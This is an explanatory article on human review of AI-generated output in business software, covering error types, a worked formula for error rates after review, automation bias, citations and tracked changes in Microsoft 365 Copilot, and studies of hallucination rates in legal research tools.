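# Human review of AI output in business software: source citations, verification and the evidence on errors

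## What a reviewer of AI output has to catch

In human review of AI output, a person checks what a language model has produced before anyone uses, sends or acts on it. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Software companies now build these models into word processors, spreadsheets, email, legal databases and medical record systems. The output may be a paragraph, a figure, a change to an existing file or a proposed action. The reviewer usually checks it inside the same program, with an accept or send button close by.

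Models do roughly five jobs in business software. They answer questions from a company's files, draft letters and reports, extract figures from documents, edit existing text and, in newer products, take actions such as sending a message or running a command. Microsoft lists text generation, summarisation, translation and classification among the tasks of the models behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs. A late check is less useful for actions than for answers, because a wrong action may have done its harm before anyone reads the log, while a wrong answer does none until somebody relies on it.

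AI output needs a human reviewer mainly because a model's false sentences are as fluent as its true ones. Microsoft warns Copilot users that generated responses "aren't guaranteed to be 100% factual" and tells them to use their own judgment in reviewing them. A model also works only from the information it is given, which may not include the different price a customer agreed to on the phone yesterday. Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result. A lawyer who files a brief, for instance, has a professional duty to verify it, however it was drafted.

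### Kinds of error

A purchasing manager might ask an assistant to summarise a forty-page supply contract and get a summary that mentions a €2 million cap on liability that isn't in the contract. This is an invented fact, the most common meaning of "hallucination". Searching the contract for the number may expose the error in seconds. But if the assistant invents a plausible clause in the contract's own vocabulary, the manager has to read the relevant pages to rule it out.

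Now suppose the summary gives the buyer a sixty-day notice period, but in the contract the sixty days bind the supplier. The assistant has misread a real fact. A manager who searches the contract for the number will find it and assume the summary is right, so this check can miss the error even though it would have caught an invented number.

A misapplied rule is even harder to catch. For example, a contract might count notice in business days while the assistant calculates the deadline in calendar days. The figures it used are all correct, so to catch the mistake the manager has to know the rule, or find the definition on page 3, and then redo the calculation.

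Two other kinds of error leave nothing suspicious where the manager is looking. An omission is a fact in the source that the output should have included but didn't. For example, a contract renews automatically for three years unless the buyer objects, and the summary doesn't mention renewal. An unwanted change happens during editing, such as when the manager asks the assistant to shorten clause 12 and it does this well but also changes a price in clause 30.

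An experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much the kind of error matters to the person checking. Its 2,784 participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure labelled as coming from an AI, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table in earlier work.

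Participants rejected 82% of the figures that contained a typing error or an invented number, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category in the table. They rejected only 31% of the figures that broke a rule about which emissions count, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

The experiment used only ten tables, and each percentage is based on very few of them, so the exact values may depend heavily on which tables the researchers chose. The ordering is still easy to believe, because people can match a number by eye but have to understand a rule to check it. The task did not include omissions or unwanted changes. Both may well be harder to catch than a wrong cell, because participants always knew which figure to look at.

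### When review lowers the error rate

The detection rate is the share of wrong items that a reviewer notices and corrects. Undercorrection is accepting a wrong item as right, and its rate is one minus the detection rate. Overcorrection is changing or rejecting a correct item, and its rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer changes or rejects.

Most participants overcorrected on one table in the experiment. The suggested figure for the technology company BlackBerry was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it, and the rest rejected it. To recognise that it was correct, they had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity.

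With both rates in hand, one can work out how many errors remain after review. Let *e* be the share of items that are wrong beforehand, *d* the detection rate and *o* the overcorrection rate. A share 1 − *d* of the wrong items gets through, and a share *o* of the right items becomes wrong. The error rate after review is therefore

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of the items that were right. For every 1,000 items the result depends on how many were wrong to begin with:

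| Wrong before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Right items the reviewer spoils | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 20 | 8 | 19.6 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 19.8 | 23.8 |

The reviewer cuts a 10% error rate to 5.8%, which is a decent use of their time. The same reviewer, working with the same care, raises a 2% error rate to about 2.8%, because there are so few errors to remove and so many correct items that they might wrongly change.

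Review lowers the error rate when it removes more errors than it adds, that is, when *ed* > (1 − *e*)*o*. The break-even point is *e* = *o*/(*d* + *o*), which for this reviewer is about 3.2%. However good the model becomes, output that has passed through this reviewer will have an error rate of at least 2%, because the reviewer introduces errors into 2% of correct work.

This reasoning rests on three assumptions. The first is that the items are separate and either right or wrong, which suits extracted figures better than prose and may leave omissions out of the count. The second is that reviewers replace every error they catch with a correct answer. Beck and colleagues counted an error as caught once the participant marked the figure as incorrect, so their percentages, if anything, overstate the detection rate in the sense used here. The third is that every overcorrection leaves a mistake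 behind. A reviewer who doubts a correct figure, looks it up and restores it loses time but does no damage, as does one who replaces a good sentence with another good sentence.

The formula also gives every error the same weight, but a missed error can do more harm than a spoiled item. One wrong dosage, for example, matters more than many needlessly reworded sentences. In such cases, each side of the condition must be multiplied by the harm from its type of error, and review can be worthwhile well below the 3.2% threshold.

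The weakest assumption is probably that the detection rate *d* stays constant when the error rate *e* changes. Suppose that half of a tool's errors are slips of the sort that participants caught 82% of the time, and half are misapplied rules, which they caught 31% of the time. The overall detection rate is 56.5%. If 10% of items are wrong and reviewers miscorrect 2% of the correct ones, review reduces the error rate to about 6.2%. If a better model then eliminates the slips, the error rate before review halves to 5%. But only misapplied rules remain, so the detection rate drops to 31% even though reviewers are as careful as before. The error rate after review is now 5.35%, slightly higher than it would be without review.

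People may well become less careful when errors are rare, though. In the experiment, four of the seven tables that counted towards the results contained an error, so the detection rate may not apply to a clerk who meets one error a week.

### Automation bias and complacency

Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, described this kind of lapse long before offices used language models. They use two terms for it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because it is usually right. The standard review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), observed that researchers had typically treated the two separately, and proposed one model, centred on attention, to explain both. It found complacency where people had several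 tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish automation bias from complacency by how the automation fails. They looked at the first failure after a long run of correct automation. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, while a failure to respond when the advice is missing reflects complacency.

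Automation bias might lead a contract manager to trust an AI assistant over their own reading of a clause. The manager thinks the clause requires sixty days' notice, but the assistant answers thirty. Even with the clause open on the screen, the manager assumes the software picked up something in the small print and writes thirty.

An accounts clerk might become complacent after software has flagged every duplicate invoice for months. The clerk, who is also answering the phone, stops opening invoices that have no flag. One day the software misses a duplicate, and the clerk pays the same bill twice. Unlike the manager, who looked at the evidence but gave it too little weight, the clerk never looked. Fewer competing tasks might have prevented the clerk's mistake, but it is less clear that they would have helped the manager.

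Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, refers to automation bias by name. It requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and requires providers to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. It does not set a detection rate that reviewers have to reach. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most document tools are not high-risk, because the category depends on the purpose that the provider intends, and drafting emails or summarising contracts is not in itself a listed use. However, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification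 of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, say that a tool can qualify if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) adds that a company can take on a provider's obligations itself if it builds an agent on a general-purpose tool to sift CVs. Human involvement has no effect on the classification, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the draft guidelines. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

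### The cost of checking

Even a reviewer who is fully aware of automation bias still has to find the error, and it is easy to underestimate how much work this takes. Unlike someone who copies a figure out of a ledger, the reviewer has to find the ledger before checking the figure. The reviewer also doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be, or when it is reasonable to stop looking.

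Beck and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 54 seconds on a table with a wrong suggestion and 55 seconds on a table with a right one. Checking therefore took about as long when there was no error to find.

After the first three tables, participants took 48 seconds per figure with the source on the same screen. At that rate, checking a report with fifty figures takes forty minutes. If 2% of the figures are wrong, a reviewer who misses nothing will find one error on average. At a detection rate of 60%, finding each error takes a little over an hour. A busy reviewer who skims instead may be making a sensible choice for themselves, since somebody else often bears the consequences of a missed error.

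Knowing when to stop checking is no easier. Suppose a reviewer has checked twenty-five of a report's fifty figures perfectly and found them all correct. If errors occur independently at a known rate of 2%, there is still a 40% chance of at least one error in the remaining figures, the same as before the review began. A clean first half justifies more confidence in the rest only if the error rate is uncertain, and the reviewer then has to judge how much more.

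Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. The manager from the earlier example can check a claim in a summary against the passage it came from, but has to read the whole forty-page contract to establish that the summary left out nothing important. By then, the manager has done most of the reading the assistant was meant to save. Software makers try to shorten the search by fetching passages from the company's files and attaching them to the answer as citations. These help a reviewer check a claim that appears in the summary, but are much less useful for noticing that the renewal clause is missing.

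## Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word: how sources and edits are shown for checking

Citations in business software usually depend on retrieval grounding, which Microsoft 365 Copilot uses when it drafts in Word. The program searches for passages relevant to a request, gives them to the language model and instructs it to base its answer on them. Without this step, a model asked about a company's latest sales could only guess, because the figures were not in its training data.

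### From a request to a cited draft

Suppose Priya, a sales manager at a pump manufacturer, asks Copilot for a paragraph on how the northern region did in the third quarter. The company's northern sales report covers exactly this, but it is stored among several hundred thousand other files.

The software first turns the request into one or more search queries. It might expand "the north" to "northern region" or add the year. A bad query at this stage can make the search miss the report the user wants.

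The search then covers only the files that Priya has permission to open, a limit Microsoft describes in posts reproduced in Releasebot's *Microsoft Copilot Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This keeps confidential files out of her draft, but a colleague with wider access could make the same request and get a different paragraph. Priya can point Copilot to the report herself. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* explains that typing a slash and a name selects a document, email or meeting as a source.

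Next, the software chooses passages. Systems of this kind commonly cut files into pieces of a few hundred words and convert each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They convert the query in the same way and rank the pieces by how close they are to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the query vector *q* and the passage vector *p*:

*q* · *p* / (|*q*| |*p*|)

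The closer the similarity score is to 1, the more alike the two texts are in meaning. But a high score doesn't mean a passage is correct or current. Last year's report on the northern region's third quarter uses nearly the same words as this year's, so it will score nearly as well.

The software puts the best passages into a prompt with Priya's request and some instructions. Almost all of the model's information about the northern region's quarter comes from those passages. If the software split the document between a table and the heading that explains its columns, the prompt may include the numbers without the explanation.

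The model then writes the paragraph one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of everything before it. Having the report in the prompt makes the figures in the draft much more likely to match those in the report, but does not guarantee it. Finally, the system links sentences to sources.

### How the link gets there

The simplest way to add citations is to have the model write them. The software numbers the passages in the prompt, the model adds a number after a sentence, and the software turns that number into a link. The model generates the number like the rest of the text, so it can be wrong. Software can easily catch a citation to a ninth passage when the prompt held only eight, but it is much harder to catch a citation to passage 3 that should have been to passage 5.

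Alternatively, the software can add links after the text is written, by comparing each sentence with the passages and linking it to the closest match. These links always lead to a real passage, but a crude comparison may link a sentence to a passage that contradicts it, because "sales rose 12%" and "sales fell 12%" are worded almost identically. The software may also find a plausible source for a sentence that the model wrote without using any source.

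A third method returns the quoted source text along with its position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one such feature, Citations, for developers in January 2025. It splits the supplied documents into sentences and returns the model's answer in segments, with the relevant source sentences attached. It gives locations as character positions in plain text files and page numbers in PDFs. The system extracts each quotation from the document instead of having the model retype it, so the quoted text does appear in the document. An application can also use the position to open the document at the quoted passage.

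A reader of the finished draft may see the same small number after a sentence in all three cases, with no sign of how it got there.

### Four questions about a citation

Copilot's paragraph for Priya includes the sentence "Northern sales rose 12% in the third quarter", with a link to the northern sales report. She would want to know four things before relying on that link.

A citation may name a source that doesn't exist, such as a "Northern Sales Report, Final" that nobody at the company ever wrote. A model can easily make up a title like this if it has to give sources without searching for any. Retrieval makes this much rarer because the software can restrict links to files it has found. It is also the easiest failure to detect, because the link won't open.

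A citation can match the draft and still point to the wrong version of a source. For example, a preliminary report from early October might show that sales rose 12%, while the final report, issued two weeks later, shows 9% because a customer returned a large shipment. If Copilot cites the preliminary report, the link opens and the figure in it matches the draft. A reviewer will notice the problem only if they know about the later version or think to look for one.

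According to release notes that Releasebot reproduces, administrators can mark up to 100 sites as authoritative in SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage for organisations. Copilot's search then ranks those sites higher. This helps when the outdated version of a document is in somebody's personal folder, but not when both versions are on the same official site.

The reviewer needs to check that the cited passage supports the sentence in the draft. Copilot might write that sales rose 12% and cite the final report, but the 12% in the cited line could be the rise in orders, while sales rose only 4%. The sentence would then be wrong even though the file, page and number were correct. A citation can also support only part of a sentence. If the draft said that sales rose 12% because of a new distributor, and the report gave the increase without a reason, the citation would support the figure but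 not the explanation. Researchers have measured how often legal research tools cite passages that don't support their statements.

*Did the model rely on the source?* This time the final report does say that sales rose 12%, so the sentence is true and the citation supports it. But the model took the figure from an email in which the sales director guessed the result before the quarter ended. The software added the link to the report afterwards because the wording matched.

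This does no harm to Priya's paragraph today. But if the finance team corrects the report to 9% and she asks for an updated draft, the model may repeat the 12% from the email and the software may again link it to the report. To test for this, a company could change the figure in a copy of the report, rerun the request with the copy in place of the original, and see whether the draft changes too. Testing every paragraph this way would be impractical, but a company could reasonably test a few dozen examples before buying a tool.

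### Citations in Word

Copilot has cited its sources in Word drafts since the summer of 2025. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Referenced sources are cited in drafted content* (2024) gives July 2025 as the release date for Word on the web, and the roadmap entry for the desktop version gives August. At that stage, the feature covered drafts based on sources the user had referenced.

In March 2026 Microsoft extended citations to editing. *What's New in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Patton, 2026) reports that they now appear automatically whenever an edit draws on the web or on Work IQ, which supplies Copilot with context from a company's files, emails and meetings. So Priya no longer has to select a file herself for the draft to show its sources.

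When a citation links to a whole file, the user still has to find the relevant line. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Deep citations in Copilot* (2025) describes planned links that go straight to the relevant part of a source, first for Word and PowerPoint files and later for meetings, web pages and PDFs.

Microsoft has postponed the general release of deep citations several times. The original date was February 2026, according to *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Updates*. By March, the Microsoft 365 Roadmap listed June, and in July Microsoft gave September as the date. By 30 September, the date had moved to February 2027, and the feature was still marked as in development. Microsoft's release notes for the following weeks, up to 17 November, don't mention it.

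The delay matters because searching can take longer than checking. Checking fifty figures takes 40 minutes at the pace Beck and colleagues measured, with the source already on the screen. If Priya needs another minute and a half to find each passage, searching adds 75 minutes. Deep citations could remove most of that searching time if she opens the links, but they wouldn't shorten the checking.

Deep citations help most with checking whether a passage supports the sentence, but they could make it slightly harder to notice that the source is the wrong one. A reader who lands directly on the sentence about the 12% increase may never see the word "preliminary" on the sales report's title page, which a reader who started at the beginning would probably pass. Showing the document's date and status beside the quoted passage would reduce this problem.

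In June, Microsoft 365 Roadmap (2026) listed a feature in development that would direct Copilot to the most relevant sections or pages of a long file before it answers. Microsoft expects this to reduce missed details and make citations easier to trace. Because the feature would take the document's structure into account, it might also prevent some errors in which a table loses its heading.

### Tracked changes and comments

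Citations are of little use for checking an edit, because a user who asks Copilot to tighten a ten-page report mainly needs to know which words it changed.

Copilot increasingly edits the document itself instead of offering text to paste in. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Copilot can edit your document by default in Word* (2026) describes direct editing as the default, with changes the user can review and reverse. However, users can only reverse changes they notice, and someone who reads only the requested edit will miss an unwanted change elsewhere.

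Word's Track Changes feature marks every insertion and deletion so that the user can accept or reject each one. In April 2026, Hendrich announced in *Copilot in Word* that Copilot could turn tracking on and record its edits word by word. This detail is valuable in a contract. If Copilot changes "may" to "must", a reviewer can see that one word marked, instead of a whole paragraph struck out and replaced with a nearly identical one.

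Copilot can also attach comments to particular text, reply to existing comments and show its progress during longer edits. These features began as a preview for Windows. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, general release was due to start in early June 2026 and finish by early July.

Microsoft's help page contradicts this, still stating that Copilot can't add or modify comments or turn tracking on or off. The page may be out of date, or the features may not have reached everyone. It confirms that Copilot's edits appear as tracked changes if tracking is already on, so it is safer to turn tracking on manually before asking for an edit. The page also warns that if Copilot edits a paragraph with a comment attached, the comment may disappear, which could remove a safeguard such as a colleague's note to check a figure with finance.

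In one situation, when it uses Work IQ in a shared document, Copilot shows its proposed changes in the chat and the user has to confirm them before it edits the document. Microsoft says this is to stop people from accidentally sharing sensitive material with collaborators. A user who checks the preview for confidential content may not check whether the figures are right.

Copilot's legal features, which Microsoft released in October 2026, also require approval before they change a document. According to Microsoft's announcement, reproduced by Releasebot, more than 1,800 users generated nearly 100,000 edits during the earlier preview, or about 55 each, and kept roughly seven in ten.

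These users kept roughly 70,000 edits and discarded 30,000, so they did not simply accept everything. But we can't work out from these figures how often they caught errors, because Microsoft didn't report how many of the kept edits were wrong or how many of the discarded ones were fine. A lawyer may also reject a correct edit as a matter of taste. Microsoft's internal evaluations scored the edits above 90% for fluency, above 95% for conciseness and above 85% for relevance, but none of these scores measures legal correctness.

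Hendrich also suggests asking Copilot to add a summary of all unresolved changes and comments to the top of a document. This could help someone decide where to start in a long contract. The summary is also AI output and can leave out an important change, so it doesn't replace reading the tracked changes, which are the actual record.

According to Microsoft's release notes from September, Copilot's replies in Excel now link to the parts of a workbook that it changed, and the change history shows which edits were Copilot's. This makes it easier to check its edits more closely than those of a colleague who knows the accounts.

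### A second model as checker

Microsoft has also tried using a second model for part of the checking. In Researcher, the Copilot agent that writes long reports from web pages and company files, a feature called Critique has one of OpenAI's GPT models write a draft and Anthropic's Claude review it. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes this as the default when an administrator has allowed Anthropic's models. Critique is available only in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Critique in Researcher* (2026) shows that general release has moved from July to December 2026.

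The second model checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether each key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source. It then produces an improved version of the report, according to a Microsoft employee's post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026).

The same post reports results on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in ten fields. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the original DRACO paper, a gain of 13.88%. That implies scores of roughly 57 for Researcher with Critique and 50 for the earlier system.

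Microsoft also compared Critique with Researcher using a single model, which is a better test of what the second model adds. Critique scored 3.33 points higher on breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 higher on presentation and 2.58 higher on factual accuracy. These gains are averages over five runs of each task, and all are statistically significant.

This is decent evidence that a second model improves reports, but perhaps not that it makes them much safer to trust. Microsoft tested its own product, and another language model, GPT-5.2, did the grading. The benchmark scores also don't show how many false claims remain in a typical report.

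If Critique mostly removes the easy errors, the person doing the final check will catch a smaller share of those that remain. The finished report also doesn't list the claims that the second model flagged as doubtful, although such a list would be a good guide to where to look.

Researcher's other new mode, Council, comes closer to providing one. It has a GPT model and a Claude model each write a complete report, and a third model summarises where they agree and differ. If one report says that northern sales rose 12% and the other says 9%, Priya knows which figure to check, and may discover two versions of the sales report. If the reports agree, the figure could still be wrong, because both models may have read the same outdated file.

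### What no citation shows

Suppose that Priya's paragraph passes every test: the final report exists, it says that northern sales rose 12%, and the model took the figure from it. But on 2 October the region's largest customer sent an email ending its contract from January. The search ranked the email too low to include because it doesn't contain the words "sales", "northern" or "third quarter". The paragraph therefore describes the region as doing very well, and Priya wouldn't learn about the lost customer even if she opened every link.

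Besides poor ranking, a document might be missing because it is in a folder that Priya can't open, or because an administrator excluded it from the index. Microsoft's November release notes describe a filter for Confluence, a program that companies use for internal wikis, that lets administrators limit the index to pages modified in the last two years. This keeps stale pages out of Copilot's answers, but it also excludes a pricing policy that nobody has edited since 2023 because it is still correct.

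Users can also limit Copilot Chat's answers to chosen sources, using a control described in itelio's *Content Sources in Copilot Chat*. Leaving out email would reduce the risk of picking up the sales director's guess, but Copilot would then miss the cancellation.

The problem grows quickly when an answer depends on several documents. If a search has an independent 80% chance of finding each relevant document, it finds everything needed for a two-document question 64% of the time, and for a four-document question only 41% of the time. A request such as "how did the north do, and why?" could easily need four documents.

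Choubey, Peng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce tested this kind of search in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, published in June 2025. They built a set of 39,190 simulated business records, including documents, meeting transcripts and chat messages. Many questions required a system to combine evidence from several places, and some had no answer in the records. The best method, which let a model search repeatedly and decide what to look for next, averaged 32.96 out of 100.

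That score is now about eighteen months old, and models have improved so much that a current system would probably do considerably better. The researchers also used artificial records and did not test Copilot, so the score does not measure Copilot's success rate. Their finding that retrieval was the main bottleneck is more useful than the score. Systems often failed to find all the evidence and then reasoned from the part they had. A better writing model can't fix this on its own, because it may just produce a more convincing answer from the same incomplete evidence.

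A second model may also miss the cancellation email. gauravanand notes that in Microsoft's tests, Critique improved citation quality mainly by making better use of the sources Researcher had already found, rather than by widening the range of sources. Council is more likely to find the email, because one model may find a document that the other missed. But if the email is in a mailbox that Priya has no permission to read, it should be missing from both reports, and she would have to hear about the cancellation from a colleague.

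## Legal research tools: how often the cited source supports the answer

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated legal research in the United States. Lawyers search the companies' databases, Lexis and Westlaw, for court decisions and statutes, and in late 2023 both companies added chatbots that answer questions from these collections. The chatbots use retrieval grounding, as Copilot does with a company's files, but their source material is much better. For example, both databases flag decisions that later courts have overruled. If linked sources make AI output reliable in any field, they should do so in legal research.

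### What the companies promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought, told customers that its assistant did not make up facts. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, told LawSites (2024), a legal technology news site, that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero".

These promises don't cover whether the cited document supports the answer. Dahn was talking about invented case names and statutes. Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, explained that "linked" means the user can open the cited document, and that a missing link means the software couldn't validate the citation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, in reply to every question and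 still be "hallucination-free" in this sense.

### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested the tools on 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't keep only those the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 depended on the place or date, such as questions on which courts disagree, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

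The researchers tested three products between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research draw on case law and statutes, while Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI draws only on practical guides by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, without giving it a database to search.

The researchers scored every answer by hand. An answer was accurate if it was right and its sources supported it, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources for its key claims. It was hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. A fourth scorer, who hadn't seen the original scores, rescored 48 of the answers and gave 85% of them the same score.

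| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | over 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The legal tools did better, but even the best hallucinated on about one question in six. The version that Magesh and colleagues published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025 gives the same range of 17% to 33%.

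Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. The two tools have similar rates in the last column mainly because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a complete answer. The rate among complete answers probably matters more to a reviewer, who has no reason to check a refusal.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough to count an answer as hallucinated. If Lexis+ AI's answers had averaged 350 words with the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate would have been about 26% instead of 17%. On this rough calculation, length explains about half of the gap between the two products. A lawyer still has to check every extra claim in a longer answer.

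### Real cases that don't support the answer

Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if it gets the law right but cites a source that doesn't support it. Their hypothetical example is an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. If the answer also gets the law wrong, they score it as incorrect. The hallucination rates include both misgrounded and incorrect answers. Most of the published examples have a real citation alongside a false statement of the law.

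One of these examples concerns a driver who can't produce identification. Lexis+ AI answered that police may search places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It described *Arturo D.*, a case in which the court upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*.

*Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.*, so the cited case is evidence that the answer is wrong, but a lawyer would discover this only by reading what the court decided. A hurried check would show only that the link opens and that the case discusses *Arturo D.*, which would probably make the lawyer more confident in the answer.

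A lawyer can catch an invented case with one search, because the case won't turn up. To catch a real case that has been misapplied, the lawyer has to open the source, work out whether the passage is the court's ruling or a non-binding remark, check that the ruling is still valid, and compare it with the answer (*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, 2026).

Warning symbols in the database don't always reveal that an answer relies on overturned law. In a trial query before the main test, Lexis+ AI treated an old standard for judging abortion laws as current. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, and Lexis showed a favourable symbol next to it. But the answer relied on a passage in *Reynolds* describing an earlier decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2022. The symbol applied only to *Reynolds*, so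 the user got no warning about *Casey*.

In many answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a red flag. If so, a feature meant to keep such cases out of answers removed only the citations, and readers had no source to check for the claims that most needed checking.

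The researchers also looked for the causes of the hallucinations, and an answer could have more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the names were similar. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often after the software had found relevant documents.

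### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the product for a purpose it wasn't designed for. In one example, the researchers asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. Ginsburg had joined the majority, and Ask Practical Law AI failed to point this out. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to the Westlaw tool, which answered correctly.

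This was a fair complaint about the comparison, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the criticism, and the researchers added the tool to their results in June. LawSites reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

Dahn replied in a post for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed accuracy of about 90% on the kinds of questions customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn thought the study's error rate might be higher because the study included types of questions that the company rarely or never saw.

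Magesh and colleagues did choose difficult questions on purpose, and they say that their rates aren't estimates for everyday use. But questions with false premises don't explain the hallucination rates, because the tools were most accurate on those. Rates also remained high on general legal research, which is what the tools are for. Dahn's post doesn't include the questions or individual grades behind the 90%, so outsiders can't check it or see how the two sets of questions differ.

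Pfeifer said that LexisNexis's own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate and that the researchers had never contacted the company. The researchers acknowledged that their results don't cover the new version of Lexis+ AI that LexisNexis released in late April, after they had finished testing.

### Newer tests of legal tools

The Stanford results are now dated. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises treating them with caution because the researchers appear to have tested older versions of the products. Errors still occur. According to the same article, a federal appeals court found mistakes in April 2026 in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. One brief can't establish an error rate, and the more systematic tests since 2024 have mostly covered other companies' products.

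The best-designed of these is a randomised trial of Vincent AI, a legal research tool from the company vLex, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. For *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues recruited 127 law students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. The students completed six assignments of the kind a junior lawyer might get, and for each one were randomly assigned to use Vincent AI, o1-preview or no AI.

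Both tools improved work quality on four of the six assignments. In its coverage of the preprint, LawSites (2025) reports gains of 8% to 15% for Vincent AI and 10% to 28% for o1-preview. Students also finished five assignments faster, by 14% to 37% with Vincent AI and 12% to 28% with o1-preview. Neither tool improved work on the one transactional task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement, and the evidence that they made work more accurate was mixed.

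The researchers found three hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI and eleven in the work done with o1-preview. According to LLRX, the rate with Vincent AI was roughly the same as with no AI. The students had a chance to catch these errors before finishing their assignments, so the trial is more relevant to human review than the Stanford test, which scored the tools' answers before any lawyer corrected them.

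With only fourteen hallucinations, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time if both tools were equally prone to error and students used them for the same amount of work. It would be more likely if one careless student produced several of the eleven. The tools also differed in more than retrieval, so we can't attribute Vincent AI's lower count to retrieval alone. Schwarcz and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI and vLex provided free access but no funding.

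*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compares AI tools with practising lawyers. Vals AI collected 200 research questions from large law firms and, in July 2025, put them to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

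The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal tools, at 80%, but the legal tools scored six points higher on the quality of their sources. The lawyers may have lost marks for brevity. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organisations, they gave a short answer that left out the exceptions and scored 18%, while every AI tool scored at least 80%.

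Graders gave each answer between zero and three points for accuracy, so an average of 80% could mean that a fifth of the answers were completely wrong and the rest perfect. It could also mean that 60% reached the right conclusion with a minor error or omission and the rest were perfect. LLRX's interpretation is roughly that one answer in five was wrong, which is about the lowest share of flawed answers that an 80% average allows. The marks for sources can't be used to work out how often a citation failed to support its claim, because graders gave the same low mark for an unsupportive citation and a missing one.

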